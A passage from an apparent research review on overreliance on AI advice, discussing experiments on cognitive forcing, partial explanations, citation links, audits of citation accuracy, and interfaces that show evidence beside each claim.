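The drop in overreliance was significant only for the half of participants who enjoy thinking more. They also trusted and liked the forcing designs less than immediate explanations, by about a third of a point on each scale. The other half showed no such dislike. This is some evidence that the people who benefited most from the designs were also the ones who disliked them.

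People who enjoy thinking accepted more wrong advice to begin with, but people who enjoy it less were no better at finding the right ingredient. They more often chose an ingredient that was neither correct nor the AI's suggestion, which lowers overreliance without reflecting good judgement.

Buçinca and colleagues worry that forcing could widen the gap between people who already do well and people who don't. They suggest stricter interventions for people less inclined to think hard, and propose using forcing only on the few decisions where it is likely to help. Stricter measures may not be enough, however. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study of 373 people in which three forcing interventions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among people with a low need for cognition.

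### Showing only part of the explanation

Another way to demand effort is to explain only part of an answer and let the user work out the rest. If an AI recommends a 14-kilometre route, a full explanation might list its three stretches of 5, 3 and 6 kilometres. A partial one might list only the first two, so the user would have to find the third on the map to confirm the total.

*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) reports two experiments with such explanations. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a weighted graph, a network of points in which each connection has a weight, such as its length. In the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. Everyone in both experiments received a suggested solution with a full explanation, a partial explanation or no explanation.

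Partial explanations significantly reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. This ranking makes more sense if people used the explanations to check the suggestions, because a partial explanation gives them less to check with. If the main obstacle were that people don't engage, leaving a gap for them to fill should have helped more than a full explanation. The gap may still have made people think, but with a benefit too small to make up for the lost information.

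This ranking covers only wrong suggestions. Better judgement would also require people to keep accepting right ones, and a partial explanation could easily make a good suggestion look doubtful. People with a high need for cognition again benefited more, this time from explanations in general.

### Friction in advice from a language model

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three changes to advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The simplest was a disclaimer that reminded people to verify the information. Another highlighted in red or pink the words that the model had given a low probability. The third, an "implicit answer", gave arguments for one option without naming it, so readers had to infer the answer.

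The researchers recruited 400 people. Each answered two logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. Everyone answered alone first, then saw advice and answered again. The advice on the LSAT questions was right about half the time. The table covers the LSAT cases in which a participant's first answer differed from the advice.

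| Advice on the LSAT questions | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Agreement gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| With an implicit answer | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

Highlighting and implicit answers significantly reduced overreliance, but people also seemed to follow less of the correct advice. To measure appropriate reliance, Bo and colleagues divided the share of correct advice that people followed by the share of wrong advice they followed. Only the disclaimer raised this ratio significantly, from 1.17 to 1.62.

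The evidence for that success is weak. Three designs on two tasks make six comparisons, and even if no design had any effect, there would be about a one-in-four chance that at least one comparison would pass the usual 5% threshold. The disclaimer's result only just passed, with a *p*-value of 0.04. The LSAT results also depend on two questions, and the disclaimer did not significantly improve the ratio in the jar task.

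Other research also suggests that disclaimers help little. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed experiments on AI errors and concluded that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one of those experiments, a warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Bo and colleagues themselves expect people to learn to ignore a warning that appears with every answer.

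The jar task shows more clearly how friction can backfire. Participants who saw an implicit answer got the steps of the model's estimate without the final calculation, so they had to do the sum to learn what the model recommended. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 400, sees advice of 600 and changes her guess to 500 has a weight of advice of 0.5. If almost any movement towards the advice counts as following it, the implicit answer reduced reliance on bad advice from 85% to 57% and on good advice from 91% to 67%. Both drops were statistically significant, and the agreement gap hardly changed. If only moving more than halfway counts, the gap fell from 19 points to zero, but the drop in reliance on good advice was not statistically significant.

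Bo and colleagues suggest that some participants were satisfied with their own guess or didn't think the advice was worth a calculation. Those who did engage spent much longer on the advice, though extra time evidently doesn't guarantee better judgement. In the jar task, participants spent nearly twice as long on an implicit answer as on ordinary advice, relative to their time on the first answer.

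People also did not notice when they had judged badly. On the LSAT questions, their confidence rose more after a wrong decision about whether to follow the advice than after a right one.

All the groups in this study, including the one that got ordinary advice, answered before seeing the advice. That is itself a forcing function, so the experiment can show what further friction adds but not whether answering first helped. Answering first wasn't enough to prevent overreliance, since people with ordinary advice still adopted more than half of the wrong answers that contradicted their own.

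### Do forcing and easier checking conflict?

The two approaches conflict when a design creates effort by withholding what people need to check the AI's answer, as partial explanations do. A pause or a request for a first answer at most delays that information, and an interface could follow either with an explanation that is easy to check.

A little arithmetic shows why the combination could work well. Suppose that people who don't check accept every answer, and that a check exposes a wrong answer with probability *r*. If a share *s* of people check, then

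overreliance = 1 − *s* × *r*

If a check exposes the error half the time (*r* = 0.5), a forcing design that raises the share of people who check from 40% to 80% reduces overreliance from 80% to 60%. If there is something definite to find and a check always exposes the error, the same design reduces overreliance from 60% to 20%, twice as large a reduction.

The explanations in the meal study listed the ingredients that the AI had recognized, so anyone who compared the list with the photograph could see that the rice was missing. A fluent argument for the wrong LSAT option has no error that is as easy to spot. The effect of making people think first also depends on what they read afterwards. In the exercise study, people who answered first and then read a contrastive explanation against their own answer accepted wrong advice as often as anyone else.

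### Effort or habit

On the cost-benefit account, an easy check reduces the effort of verifying the AI's answer, and forcing increases the effort of accepting it. Vasconcelos and colleagues also suggest that forcing may have worked in the meal study by making the task harder. That can't be the whole explanation, because people in their own maze tasks overrelied more when the task was hard.

Having people answer before they see the AI's advice fits the account better if it removes the effort saving that makes the advice attractive. Once Dana has solved the hard maze, accepting the AI's exit no longer saves her any effort, so she has no reason to give up an answer she is sure of. She can still avoid the effort by entering a careless first guess.

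Several results favour the cost-benefit account. Highlighted paths reduced overreliance on hard mazes, although nothing forced people to look at the paths. A larger bonus did too. Full explanations worked better than partial ones. In the jar task, when people had to calculate the recommendation, many ignored it even when it was good.

In other results, overreliance looks more like habit. Participants in the meal study rated the task as no more difficult with forcing than with immediate explanations (2.84 and 2.86 out of 5), yet they overrelied less with forcing. An interruption could reduce overreliance by making people notice a mistake, without demanding much work.

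Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested such designs on 214 people who used AI for writing tasks. Before judging the AI's draft, some participants answered questions about its plan, the list of steps it proposed to follow. Asking what the plan took for granted reduced overreliance most, without increasing mental load. Asking what would happen if a key step changed worked less well, though users considered it more helpful. Asking both questions worked no better than asking only the first, which suggests that these questions do not reduce overreliance only by making it take more effort to accept the draft.

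Incentives and reflection also seem to change behaviour in different ways. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) compared a reward with feedback intended to make learners think about their own thinking. Learners in the reward group used a language-model assistant less overall and reported more effort, but they still asked it for the answer on 63% of items. Learners given the feedback did so on 51% of items, asked for hints and intermediate steps more often, and reported less effort. These figures measure what learners requested, not whether they accepted wrong answers.

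Neither account fits the results for need for cognition very well. People who enjoy thinking should mind checking less and so need less forcing, yet they accepted 77% of the wrong suggestions when nothing interrupted them, which suggests they did so out of habit. But interruptions were less effective for people who dislike effort, as one would expect if they noticed the chance to think and decided it wasn't worth taking.

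### How an experiment could separate them

Forcing designs usually both interrupt people and require effort from them. An experiment could separate the two using the hard mazes again. One group would wait ten seconds before each suggestion and receive extra pay for the time, so that they were interrupted but lost little by it. Another would have no pause but lose a cent whenever they accepted the AI's exit. A third group would face both, and a fourth neither. Within each group, half the participants could open a highlighted path and the other half a written one.

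If habit is the main cause of overreliance, the pause should reduce it more than the fee does, and many people would leave even the highlighted path unopened until something interrupted them. If people are instead judging whether checking is worth the effort, the fee should reduce overreliance more, and they would open the highlighted path without a pause. The fee might also make people reject right answers, so the researchers would have to report both the share of wrong answers accepted and the share of right answers rejected.

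They would also need to record who opened and traced the path. Blanchard and colleagues note that nearly all the studies they reviewed measured reliance, but few directly measured whether people doubted an answer or tried to verify it. A questionnaire would be a poor substitute for these records for now. *How to Measure Cognitive Engagement in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making?*, by Fischer and Schraffenberger, notes that no simple measure of engagement exists and offers only a starting point for one.

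The experiment should run for weeks, because a new fee also attracts attention and could interrupt people as effectively as a pause. Once people got used to both, a pause that worked by breaking a habit should lose much of its effect, while the fee would still cost them a cent.

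## Attaching sources to an answer

A link to a source lets people check an answer against material that the AI system did not write, whereas a forced pause only gives them time to doubt the answer. Researchers can also record who opens the link.

A source attribution, such as a link or a citation, directs the reader to material outside the system, while an explanation gives reasons for the answer. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, and it answers no. An explanation would add that Brazil has about 213 million of the continent's 440 million people, or 48%. A source attribution would point to a page of population figures. Feature attribution, despite its similar name, identifies the parts of the input that most influenced the output, which here might be the words "two thirds" and "Brazil".

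The sources attached to an answer may not be ones the model used to write it. In the experiment reported in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), ChatGPT wrote each answer first, then the researchers' software searched Google for related pages and attached the top results. Those pages could help a reader check the answer, but they had played no part in producing it. Many chatbots now search before they write, so their links may well lead to material they used. Even then, the model can misread a page or add something that isn't there.

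Users may not notice the difference. One interviewee in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, who had technical knowledge of language models, said that a citation implied the information had come from the cited source.

### A way to check or a badge of credibility

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, who conducted that interview, say that links could reduce overreliance, because people can open them and discover that the answer is wrong. But links could also increase it, because people may take them as a sign of credibility and accept the answer without opening any.

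Both reactions can occur in the same person. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight users of AI tools. One said that a link made it seem as if the chatbot had done research for its answer, but had also followed links from chatbots to websites that were fake or didn't exist. Another would open a link, but probably not when in a rush, because checking meant extra work.

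Kim and colleagues first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions while thinking aloud. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 of 48 cases, and participants ended up agreeing with it in nine of those. Participants then retried the same questions with suggested prompts, such as a request for sources. Across both rounds, participants gave the right answer in 11 cases where ChatGPT had been wrong, and in seven of those they had checked sources.

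One question was how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if each square held twice as many as the one before. ChatGPT's answer was based on the wrong board size. A participant accepted it at first, then read the sources and corrected it. However, in four of the 30 cases in which participants checked sources, they still agreed with a wrong answer.

### The experiment with 308 people

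These sessions suggested that links help, but participants had chosen when to ask for sources. Kim and colleagues therefore ran a preregistered experiment that randomized who saw links and when.

The researchers wrote 32 factual questions, each with two possible answers, based on children's books of surprising facts, and kept the 12 that fewer than half of a pilot group got right. Each of the 308 participants answered eight questions with help from "Theta", a fictional AI. Theta's answer was either right or wrong, came with or without an explanation, and came with or without three links. Each participant saw all eight combinations once, so Theta was wrong half the time, though nobody told participants this or gave them feedback. They could open Theta's links but were told not to search the web themselves.

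ChatGPT wrote the explanations. To get a plausible explanation for a wrong answer, the researchers asked it why that answer was correct. They gave Perplexity, an AI search engine, the same prompts and chose three of its sources at random. All the pages were real and relevant, and they tended to be accurate even when the prompt assumed a wrong answer. Someone who opened a link below a wrong answer therefore had a good chance of finding evidence against it.

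The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

| | Answer only | Answer and explanation | Answer and links | Answer, explanation and links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Theta was wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

When people saw only the answer, they agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones. This is probably because the researchers had kept the questions that most people guessed wrong on their own.

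When Theta gave no explanation, links lowered agreement with wrong answers by ten points and raised agreement with right answers by six. A general change in trust would have moved both in the same direction. The difference between the two effects was statistically significant (*p* = 0.002), but Kim and colleagues did not report the six-point rise alone as significant. The evidence that links reduced overreliance is therefore stronger than the evidence that they reduced underreliance.

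Explanations raised agreement with Theta whether it was right or wrong. When an explanation was present, adding links lowered agreement with wrong answers by about six points and raised agreement with right answers by about two. Links made a larger difference without an explanation, but the experiment could not establish that explanations weaken their effect. Chatbots usually provide both explanations and links, and in this experiment people agreed with wrong answers that had both almost as often as with wrong answers that had neither.

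Links also made Theta's wrong answers look better supported on average, even though fewer people accepted them. When wrong answers came without an explanation, participants rated how well Theta justified them at 3.90 out of 7 with links and 2.81 without. With links, participants were less likely to want to ask a follow-up question about those answers (47% instead of 65%) and more confident in their own final answers (5.43 instead of 4.92 out of 7).

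A likely reason is that the averages combine people who reacted differently. Some found the mistake by reading a linked page and could reject Theta's answer with confidence. Others may have seen three web addresses and felt reassured. Links raised the justification rating more for right answers, from 2.58 to 4.45, which suggests that the pages' contents also mattered.

### Explanations that contradicted themselves

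Three of the twelve explanations that ChatGPT wrote for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave the population as 213 million out of 430 million. Another said that skin contains a higher percentage of water than lungs, then gave 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. The third said that the platypus is the only mammal that doesn't give birth to live young, then mentioned echidnas as another.

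Participants agreed with the wrong answer in 69.7% of cases when the explanation contradicted itself and in 83.3% when it did not. A reader could spot the contradictions without opening a link or knowing the subject, much as people in the maze experiments could see that a suggested path ran through a wall. Nineteen participants wrote that they had disagreed with Theta because it contradicted itself.

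However, the researchers did not randomise the contradictions. Each was tied to one question, so the 13.6-point difference may partly reflect how plausible the wrong answers to those three questions were. A fair test would show some people a wrong explanation with the contradiction and others the same explanation without it. None of the explanations for right answers contradicted themselves, so the data also can't show whether a contradiction would make people reject good advice.

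Even if the contradictions caused the whole difference, participants still accepted an answer seven times out of ten when its own explanation refuted it within 180 words. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect and highlight contradictions, which would help people who read quickly or don't do the arithmetic.

### Did people open the links?

Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link, although each received four answers with links. Another 45 opened at least one link in each of the four answers, and the remaining 74 did so in only some. Overall, participants opened a link in 26% of the answers that had links.

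In the think-aloud study, people checked sources in 64% of the cases where ChatGPT provided them, but a researcher was watching and they had often asked for the sources themselves. The lower figure is probably closer to what people do alone, although online participants who want to finish a paid study may check less than someone with a question that matters to them.

People who opened a link were more accurate.

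| | Correct answers, no links shown | Correct answers, links shown but not opened | Correct answers, at least one link opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theta was right | 72.7% | 74.8% | 81.7% |
| Theta was wrong | 19.5% | 24.2% | 37.0% |

This comparison can't show that opening the links caused the improvement, because participants chose whether to open them. Those who did may also read more carefully or be more willing to disagree with an AI. Opening a link was associated with spending about twice as long on the question, 2.1 minutes instead of 1.1, and the extra time to think could explain part of the improvement. To test whether opening links helps, researchers would have to randomly assign some participants to open a source.

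The figures do allow a rough estimate of where the fall in overreliance came from. Averaged over answers with and without explanations, agreement with wrong answers was 80.5% without links and 72.6% with them, a fall of about 8 points. Participants opened a link for a quarter of the wrong answers that had any, and accepted 63.0% of those. They accepted 75.8% of the rest. If both groups would otherwise have accepted 80.5%, then

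fall from opened links = 0.25 × (80.5 − 63.0) ≈ 4.4 points

fall from unopened links = 0.75 × (80.5 − 75.8) ≈ 3.5 points

Opening links would then account for a little over half of the fall, or less if the people who opened them would have been more sceptical anyway. It's hard to see how an unopened link could help someone notice a mistake, unless seeing it reminds them that they can check the answer. The difference among people who opened nothing is also small enough to be chance. The badge prediction implies that unopened links would make people accept more wrong answers, but there is no sign of that.

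The benefit was modest partly because participants opened links about as often when Theta was right as when it was wrong. Without an explanation, they opened links for 28.2% of right answers and 27.9% of wrong ones. With an explanation, the figures were 25.0% and 22.1%. Participants could not tell which answers needed checking, so most of their effort either missed the errors or confirmed answers that were already right.

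Second, people who opened a link still accepted 63% of wrong answers, so opening one revealed the mistake at most 37% of the time. In the mazes, a check was almost certain to reveal a wrong answer. A link opens a whole page, and the user must find the relevant fact there and compare it with the answer.

### When the links are bad

The links in Kim and colleagues' experiment mostly led to good pages. If links reassure people who never open them, links to useless pages should reassure those people just as much.

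Ding and colleagues tested this with 303 people, who each asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rated their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to receive answers with zero, one or five citations. For some of the participants with citations, the software replaced the relevant pages with random ones found for other people's questions. Each citation appeared as a number, and moving the mouse over it displayed the page's address.

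Mean trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not significant, so a single citation seems to have produced nearly all the increase in trust.

Ding and colleagues conclude that citations raised trust even when they were random, but their figures support this only weakly. In their statistical model, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points, and making them random reduced that gain by 0.27. Random citations therefore raised trust by about 0.13 points over no citations, which could easily be chance with this many ratings. The model also treats ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten people, so all these results look more certain than they are.

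The 0.27-point gap in average trust between answers with relevant citations and those with random ones is also puzzling. Participants could discover that a citation was random only by moving the mouse over it, and they did this for just under 10% of answers with citations. So few checks could produce the gap only if trust fell sharply after each one, yet checked answers with random citations still averaged 7.55. Differences between the people in the two groups probably explain much of the gap.

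Participants who checked citations also trusted the answers less. Ding and colleagues think this is because people check when they already have doubts, which fits the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means not monitoring them. Checking might also have lowered trust, if a person saw an irrelevant web address. But trust ratings for later answers did not fall significantly after someone had checked a random citation, which makes the first explanation somewhat more likely.

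Better evidence for the badge prediction comes from Li and Aral's *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025). They showed 4,927 American adults search results on nine topics, such as inflation and vaccine schedules. The AI-generated text came from Google and was the same in every version, but some participants saw it with reference links. Some links were valid, and others were broken or led to invented references.

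Li and Aral found that links significantly raised participants' trust in the AI text and their willingness to share it, and that the increase was the same whether or not the links were valid. The effect varied by topic, reaching significance for only three of the nine, and was larger among people without a college degree. Links also encouraged checking, as participants who had them clicked more and spent longer on the results than those who saw AI text without them.

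Neither study measured overreliance, which means accepting wrong advice. Ding and colleagues did not record which answers were right, and Li and Aral varied the links but not the accuracy of the text. Several of their topics were political disputes with no single right answer. A reader who trusts a true statement more because it has a broken link may be reasoning poorly, but is not overrelying on the AI.

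Warren and colleagues varied whether answers were correct in an experiment with 5,151 American users of AI. Each participant rated one example conversation about gardening, mathematics or medicine, which showed icons for sources, the AI's confidence, both or neither. Sources had a small effect on how people perceived the chatbot, and it disappeared once they learned whether the answer was correct. Outside an experiment, people often never find out, so the effect may persist.

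### How people check chatbots in practice

People report more checking than researchers observe. Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American AI users, and only 39 said they never verified a chatbot's answers. Looking at the sources it provided was among the three most common methods. The survey asked about habits over many conversations, so the responses don't directly contradict the clicking data, but they are a poor basis for assuming that users open the links they see.

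Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, watched 12 students use nine chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They asked the students to judge whether each answer was accurate but did not mention references. The students hovered over and clicked references at rates below 25% on every chatbot. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, with a hover rate of about 22% and a click rate of about 12%. Twelve students are too few to rank the chatbots, but the low rates are notable because the students' task was to judge accuracy.

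Some people check answers without using the chatbot's links. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that was right on half of them and had been instructed to provide links with every answer. Participants could also search the web freely, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Only 1% of the pages that weren't AI tools came from the chatbot's links, so counting only clicks on those links would have missed nearly all the checking.

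Even so, participants continued to accept wrong answers. Whether they checked an answer depended mainly on what they already thought of chatbots, and much less on the answer itself. Some checked every answer and others checked none, like the people in the previous experiment who opened links for all four answers or for none.

Visiting ordinary web pages was not associated with better accuracy in this study, but consulting another AI tool was. The choice of questions may explain the first result. Yazan and colleagues looked for questions on which online sources conflict, and the chatbot's wrong answer was always the most common misleading one in search results. For example, it said that a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right in 2000, when the correct year is 2009, and a search could easily turn up the same mistake. A page that repeats an error does more harm than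 a broken link, because a careful user will take it as confirmation.

### Whether cited pages support the answers

A user who opens a citation may find that the page doesn't exist, or that it exists but doesn't support the claim. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) points out that most audits of AI research tools check whether sources support the claims but don't separately test whether the links work.

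Auditors usually measure support by asking whether the cited passage entails the claim, meaning that the claim must be true if the passage is. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) traces this approach to earlier work, including a 2023 audit by Liu and colleagues that introduced two measures. Citation recall is the share of an answer's statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they accompany. A chatbot can have good precision and still leave much of its answer unsupported. For example, if an answer contains four statements, three of which have one link each, and two of the links fully support their statements, recall is two out of four, or 50%, and precision is two out of three, or 67%.

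Estimates of how often citations are accurate vary widely across recent audits. *DeepTRACE* (2025) examined AI search engines and "deep research" agents, which search many pages and write a report. The paper on reference hallucinations describes an audit by Du and colleagues (2025), which gave such agents 100 doctoral-level research tasks, and DRACO (2026), a set of 100 tasks drawn from real use of Perplexity. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of work on AI search, summarises an audit by Xu and colleagues (2026) that split answers into individual claims.

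| Audit | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepTRACE* | Citation accuracy | 40–80%, depending on the system |
| Du and colleagues | Citation accuracy | 78% for OpenAI's research agent, 94% for Claude with search |
| DRACO | Citation quality | 65% for the best system |
| Xu and colleagues | Claims without sufficient support | About 11% of 98,020 |

The audits tested different systems on different questions and counted different things, so the table can't show whether citations are improving. *DeepTRACE* used a language model to judge whether sources supported the answers, after comparing its judgements with people's. Asking the same question again may also bring up different sources, which *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* says earlier audits ignored. The figures do show that a user can't assume a link supports the sentence next to it.

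A supporting page may be unreliable. According to the survey of AI search, Vykopal and colleagues (2026) rated between 71% and 86% of sources as credible, depending on the chatbot and topic. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) ran a detector on 19,154 cited pages, and it labelled about 16% as AI-generated. Such detectors make mistakes, but if a cited page is AI-generated, it may not offer the independent check that users expect.

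References to reputable websites can still be irrelevant or inaccurate. Ouyang and Narechania rated 1,517 references from the nine chatbots on a four-point scale for several qualities. Qwen's references scored second highest for authority, at 3.22, but lowest for relevance and accuracy, at 2.03 and 2.27. Mistral's scored lowest for authority and second highest for relevance. One researcher made the ratings and agreed them with a colleague, so small differences mean little, but these differences are large. Someone who judged Qwen's references by the websites' names would have overrated them.

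The sources attached to wrong answers matter most for overreliance, and overall citation accuracy doesn't measure them separately. Suppose a chatbot is right 90% of the time, and every right answer has a good link. Its citations could be 90% accurate even if every wrong answer linked to an irrelevant page. Users who checked the link on a wrong answer would then find nothing useful.

### Which prediction holds

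The two effects can occur together, so what matters is which is larger. Suppose people open a source for a share *s* of wrong answers. Opening it lowers their acceptance of a wrong answer by *d* points, while an unopened link raises acceptance by *b* points because it looks credible. Then

change in overreliance = (1 − *s*) × *b* − *s* × *d*

If people open sources for a quarter of wrong answers, links reduce overreliance only when *d* is more than three times *b*. If they open them for a tenth, *d* must be more than nine times *b*.

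In Kim and colleagues' experiment, *s* was one quarter and *d* was about 17 points, by the estimate above. With those values, links would have reduced overreliance even if unopened links had raised it by five points, and there was no sign that unopened links raised it at all. The prediction about checking held because the pages were accurate and enough people opened them.

The best evidence for the badge prediction comes from what people say about an answer. Li and Aral found that links raised trust whether or not they worked, and Kim and colleagues found that links made wrong answers seem better justified. No study here shows that this reassurance makes people accept more wrong answers. Such an effect would be most likely where few people open the links, or where the pages are broken, irrelevant or mistaken. If a page is broken or irrelevant, *d* may be close to zero, and any badge effect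 would increase overreliance. If the page repeats the error, *d* could be negative, and overreliance might rise even among people who check.

To test this directly, researchers would need to vary both answer accuracy and link quality in one experiment and record which answers people accept. They should also try an AI that is right much more than half the time, which would probably lower *s*.

Designers can try to raise both *s* and *d*. Kim and colleagues suggest placing sources above the explanation, since participants opened slightly fewer links when there was an explanation, though the difference was not quite statistically significant. But even with a more prominent link, the user still has to find the relevant sentence on the page. People interviewed by Warren and colleagues preferred to see the excerpt itself, connected to the claim it supports.

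## Showing the evidence beside each claim

An interface can find the relevant sentence in a source and display it next to the claim. This combines source attribution with easier checking, because the material still comes from outside the AI system but the user doesn't have to open a page and search it. For a claim about numbers, the interface can show the data and the calculation instead.

### What it takes to check one claim

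Suppose a chatbot's answer about wind power includes the claim that a windmill on a good site can repay the energy used to build it within three years. Elena wants to check this. Opening a page takes her 10 seconds, searching one from top to bottom takes 50, and comparing a passage with the claim takes 10. (These figures are invented.)

If the answer ends with a list of five links, Elena doesn't know which page to open. If the passage is equally likely to be on any of them, she will search an average of two pages without finding it, then find it about halfway down the next. With an inline citation, a link placed directly after the claim, she opens only one page but still has to search it. With a quoted passage, she only has to read it and compare it with the claim.

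| What the answer provides | Time if a page supports the claim | Time if no page does |
|---|---|---|
| List of five links | 2 × 60 + 10 + 25 + 10 = 165 seconds | 5 × 60 = 300 seconds |
| Inline citation | 10 + 25 + 10 = 45 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Quoted passage | 10 seconds | 10 seconds |

When claims come only with links, the unsupported ones take the longest to check. Elena can stop as soon as she finds a supporting passage, but she can't conclude that there isn't one until she has searched the whole source. If she is in a hurry, she is most likely to give up on the claims that most need checking. A quoted passage avoids this problem, because an irrelevant passage takes no longer to read than a relevant one. She may still want to open the page to judge the source or read the surrounding text.

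The people Warren and colleagues interviewed expected excerpts to save them effort and to help them spot invented content.

*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to numbers. In its example, a product manager at an online shop asks a chatbot where foreign customers run into trouble. The chatbot replies that 31.30% of users leave between putting an item in the cart and starting to pay. Ordinary chatbots offer their program code as evidence, so to check the figure she would have to combine results from two separate pieces of code.

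In the interface that Law and colleagues built, she moves the mouse over the number and sees how the software calculated it. The software selected visits from South Africa on mobile devices. Visitors added an item to the cart in 67.3% of these visits and reached the checkout in 36%, a difference of 31.3 points. The panel also makes clear that 31.3% is a share of all these visits. Among visitors who added an item to the cart, nearly half left before the checkout.

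### Evidence inside a fact-checking tool

In *Show me the evidence*, 208 crowd workers each assessed an AI system's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. One claim was that a windmill could spin until it fell apart without generating the energy invested in it. The screen showed the AI's verdict, its certainty as a percentage, and two boxes that opened the documents behind the verdict. Participants had five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the verdict or "do more research".

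The experiment had a three-by-two-by-two design. Participants in one group saw the AI's reasons for its verdict, those in another saw reasons for its level of certainty, such as conflicts between the documents, and those in a third saw no explanation. In each group, the AI was right on half of the claims, and its certainty was above 50% on half of them.

All but three participants opened at least one document, and 64% opened both documents for every claim. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, by contrast, participants opened links for only about a quarter of the answers that had them. Having the documents on the same screen probably helped, but the tasks also differed, and participants may have thought fact-checking was more important than trivia. A button labelled "do more research" may also have prompted them to read.

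Participants used explanations as a partial substitute for the documents. Without an explanation, 83% of participants opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one. The type of explanation did not significantly affect how often people used the AI's verdict.

| Explanation | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | Agreement gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 36% | 37 points |
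| Reasons for the verdict | 76% | 39% | 37 points |
| Reasons for the certainty | 71% | 32% | 39 points |

Participants used a right verdict or declined a wrong one in about 69% of cases, with almost no difference between the groups. But someone who thought the AI was probably right could still decline its verdict and ask for more research, so both acceptance shares may be lower than they would be in a plain choice between true and false.

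The gaps are large compared with those in most of the earlier experiments. Every group had the evidence, though, so the experiment can't show whether the gaps would have been smaller without it. The comparison between right and wrong verdicts also used only four claims of each kind, and the AI's mistakes may have been easy to notice.

Explanations of the verdict did not significantly increase overreliance, although one-sided explanations have in other studies. The researchers suggest that people in this study could compare the explanations with the documents they cited and notice mismatches, which some participants described doing.

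The AI's stated certainty swayed people even when they had the evidence at hand. Participants used 63% of the high-certainty verdicts and 47% of the low-certainty ones, although the researchers had balanced the claims so that certainty gave no information about whether the AI was right.

The study measured trust separately, with a questionnaire at the end, and found no difference between the explanation groups. People who trusted the AI more used its verdicts more often (a correlation of 0.43) and reported using the evidence less (−0.29). The paper also gives negative correlations between trust and use of the verdict within all three groups, which are hard to reconcile with the positive overall figure. They may be the correlations for use of the evidence instead, since they average about −0.29.

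In an early trial of the task, people were asked only whether each claim was true, and they often read the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers then changed the question and added the time limit to direct attention back to the AI's verdict. The early trial suggests that users may not need the verdict if the evidence is short and easy to reach.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) reprints this study as a thesis chapter, so the two publications count as one experiment.

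### Matching an answer to research papers

A chatbot's answer about several research papers may contain dozens of claims. *PaperTrail* describes an interface that uses a language model to extract claims from the papers and each answer, then match them. When a user clicks a claim in the answer, the interface highlights the matching claim from a paper and its supporting passage. It also lists relevant claims that the answer left out, and a bar shows how many the answer covers.

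Twenty-six NASA scientists and engineers each did two editing tasks, one with PaperTrail and the other with a simpler interface. One task was to edit an AI-written comparison of four papers about missions to Mars, and the other was to edit an AI-written defence of one of those papers against criticism. The simpler interface already displayed the original passage when people clicked a highlighted sentence, so the experiment tested only whether more detailed evidence helps.

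Trust in the language model fell from 4.22 to 3.68 on a seven-point scale (*d* = 0.44, a little under half a standard deviation). The researchers measured reliance by how much of the AI's wording people kept, ignoring common words such as "the". That score was 0.73 with the simpler interface and 0.75 with PaperTrail, not a significant difference (*p* = 0.313). People's confidence in their edited texts did not change significantly either.

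The paper offers three possible explanations for why people trusted the AI less but did not edit its text more:

- Learning a complicated interface took attention away from the writing.
- People may have trusted the interface to alert them to problems, which made up for their doubts about the model.
- Some people may have become more cautious and others less, so that the average hardly moved.

Participants' comments suggest a simpler reason, a lack of time, which more than half of them mentioned. They had about 20 minutes per task, and an annotated answer took around 90 seconds to appear. One said the time limit had made them depend on the AI more. The cost-benefit account of overreliance would predict this, because evidence can make a claim look doubtful without making it quicker to rewrite.

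The sample is too small to show that behaviour stayed the same. If each person's two reliance scores were moderately correlated, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points. The analysis also excluded 12 of the 38 people who finished, including some who rushed through without using the interface. These people may well be among the most likely to accept a draft unchecked.

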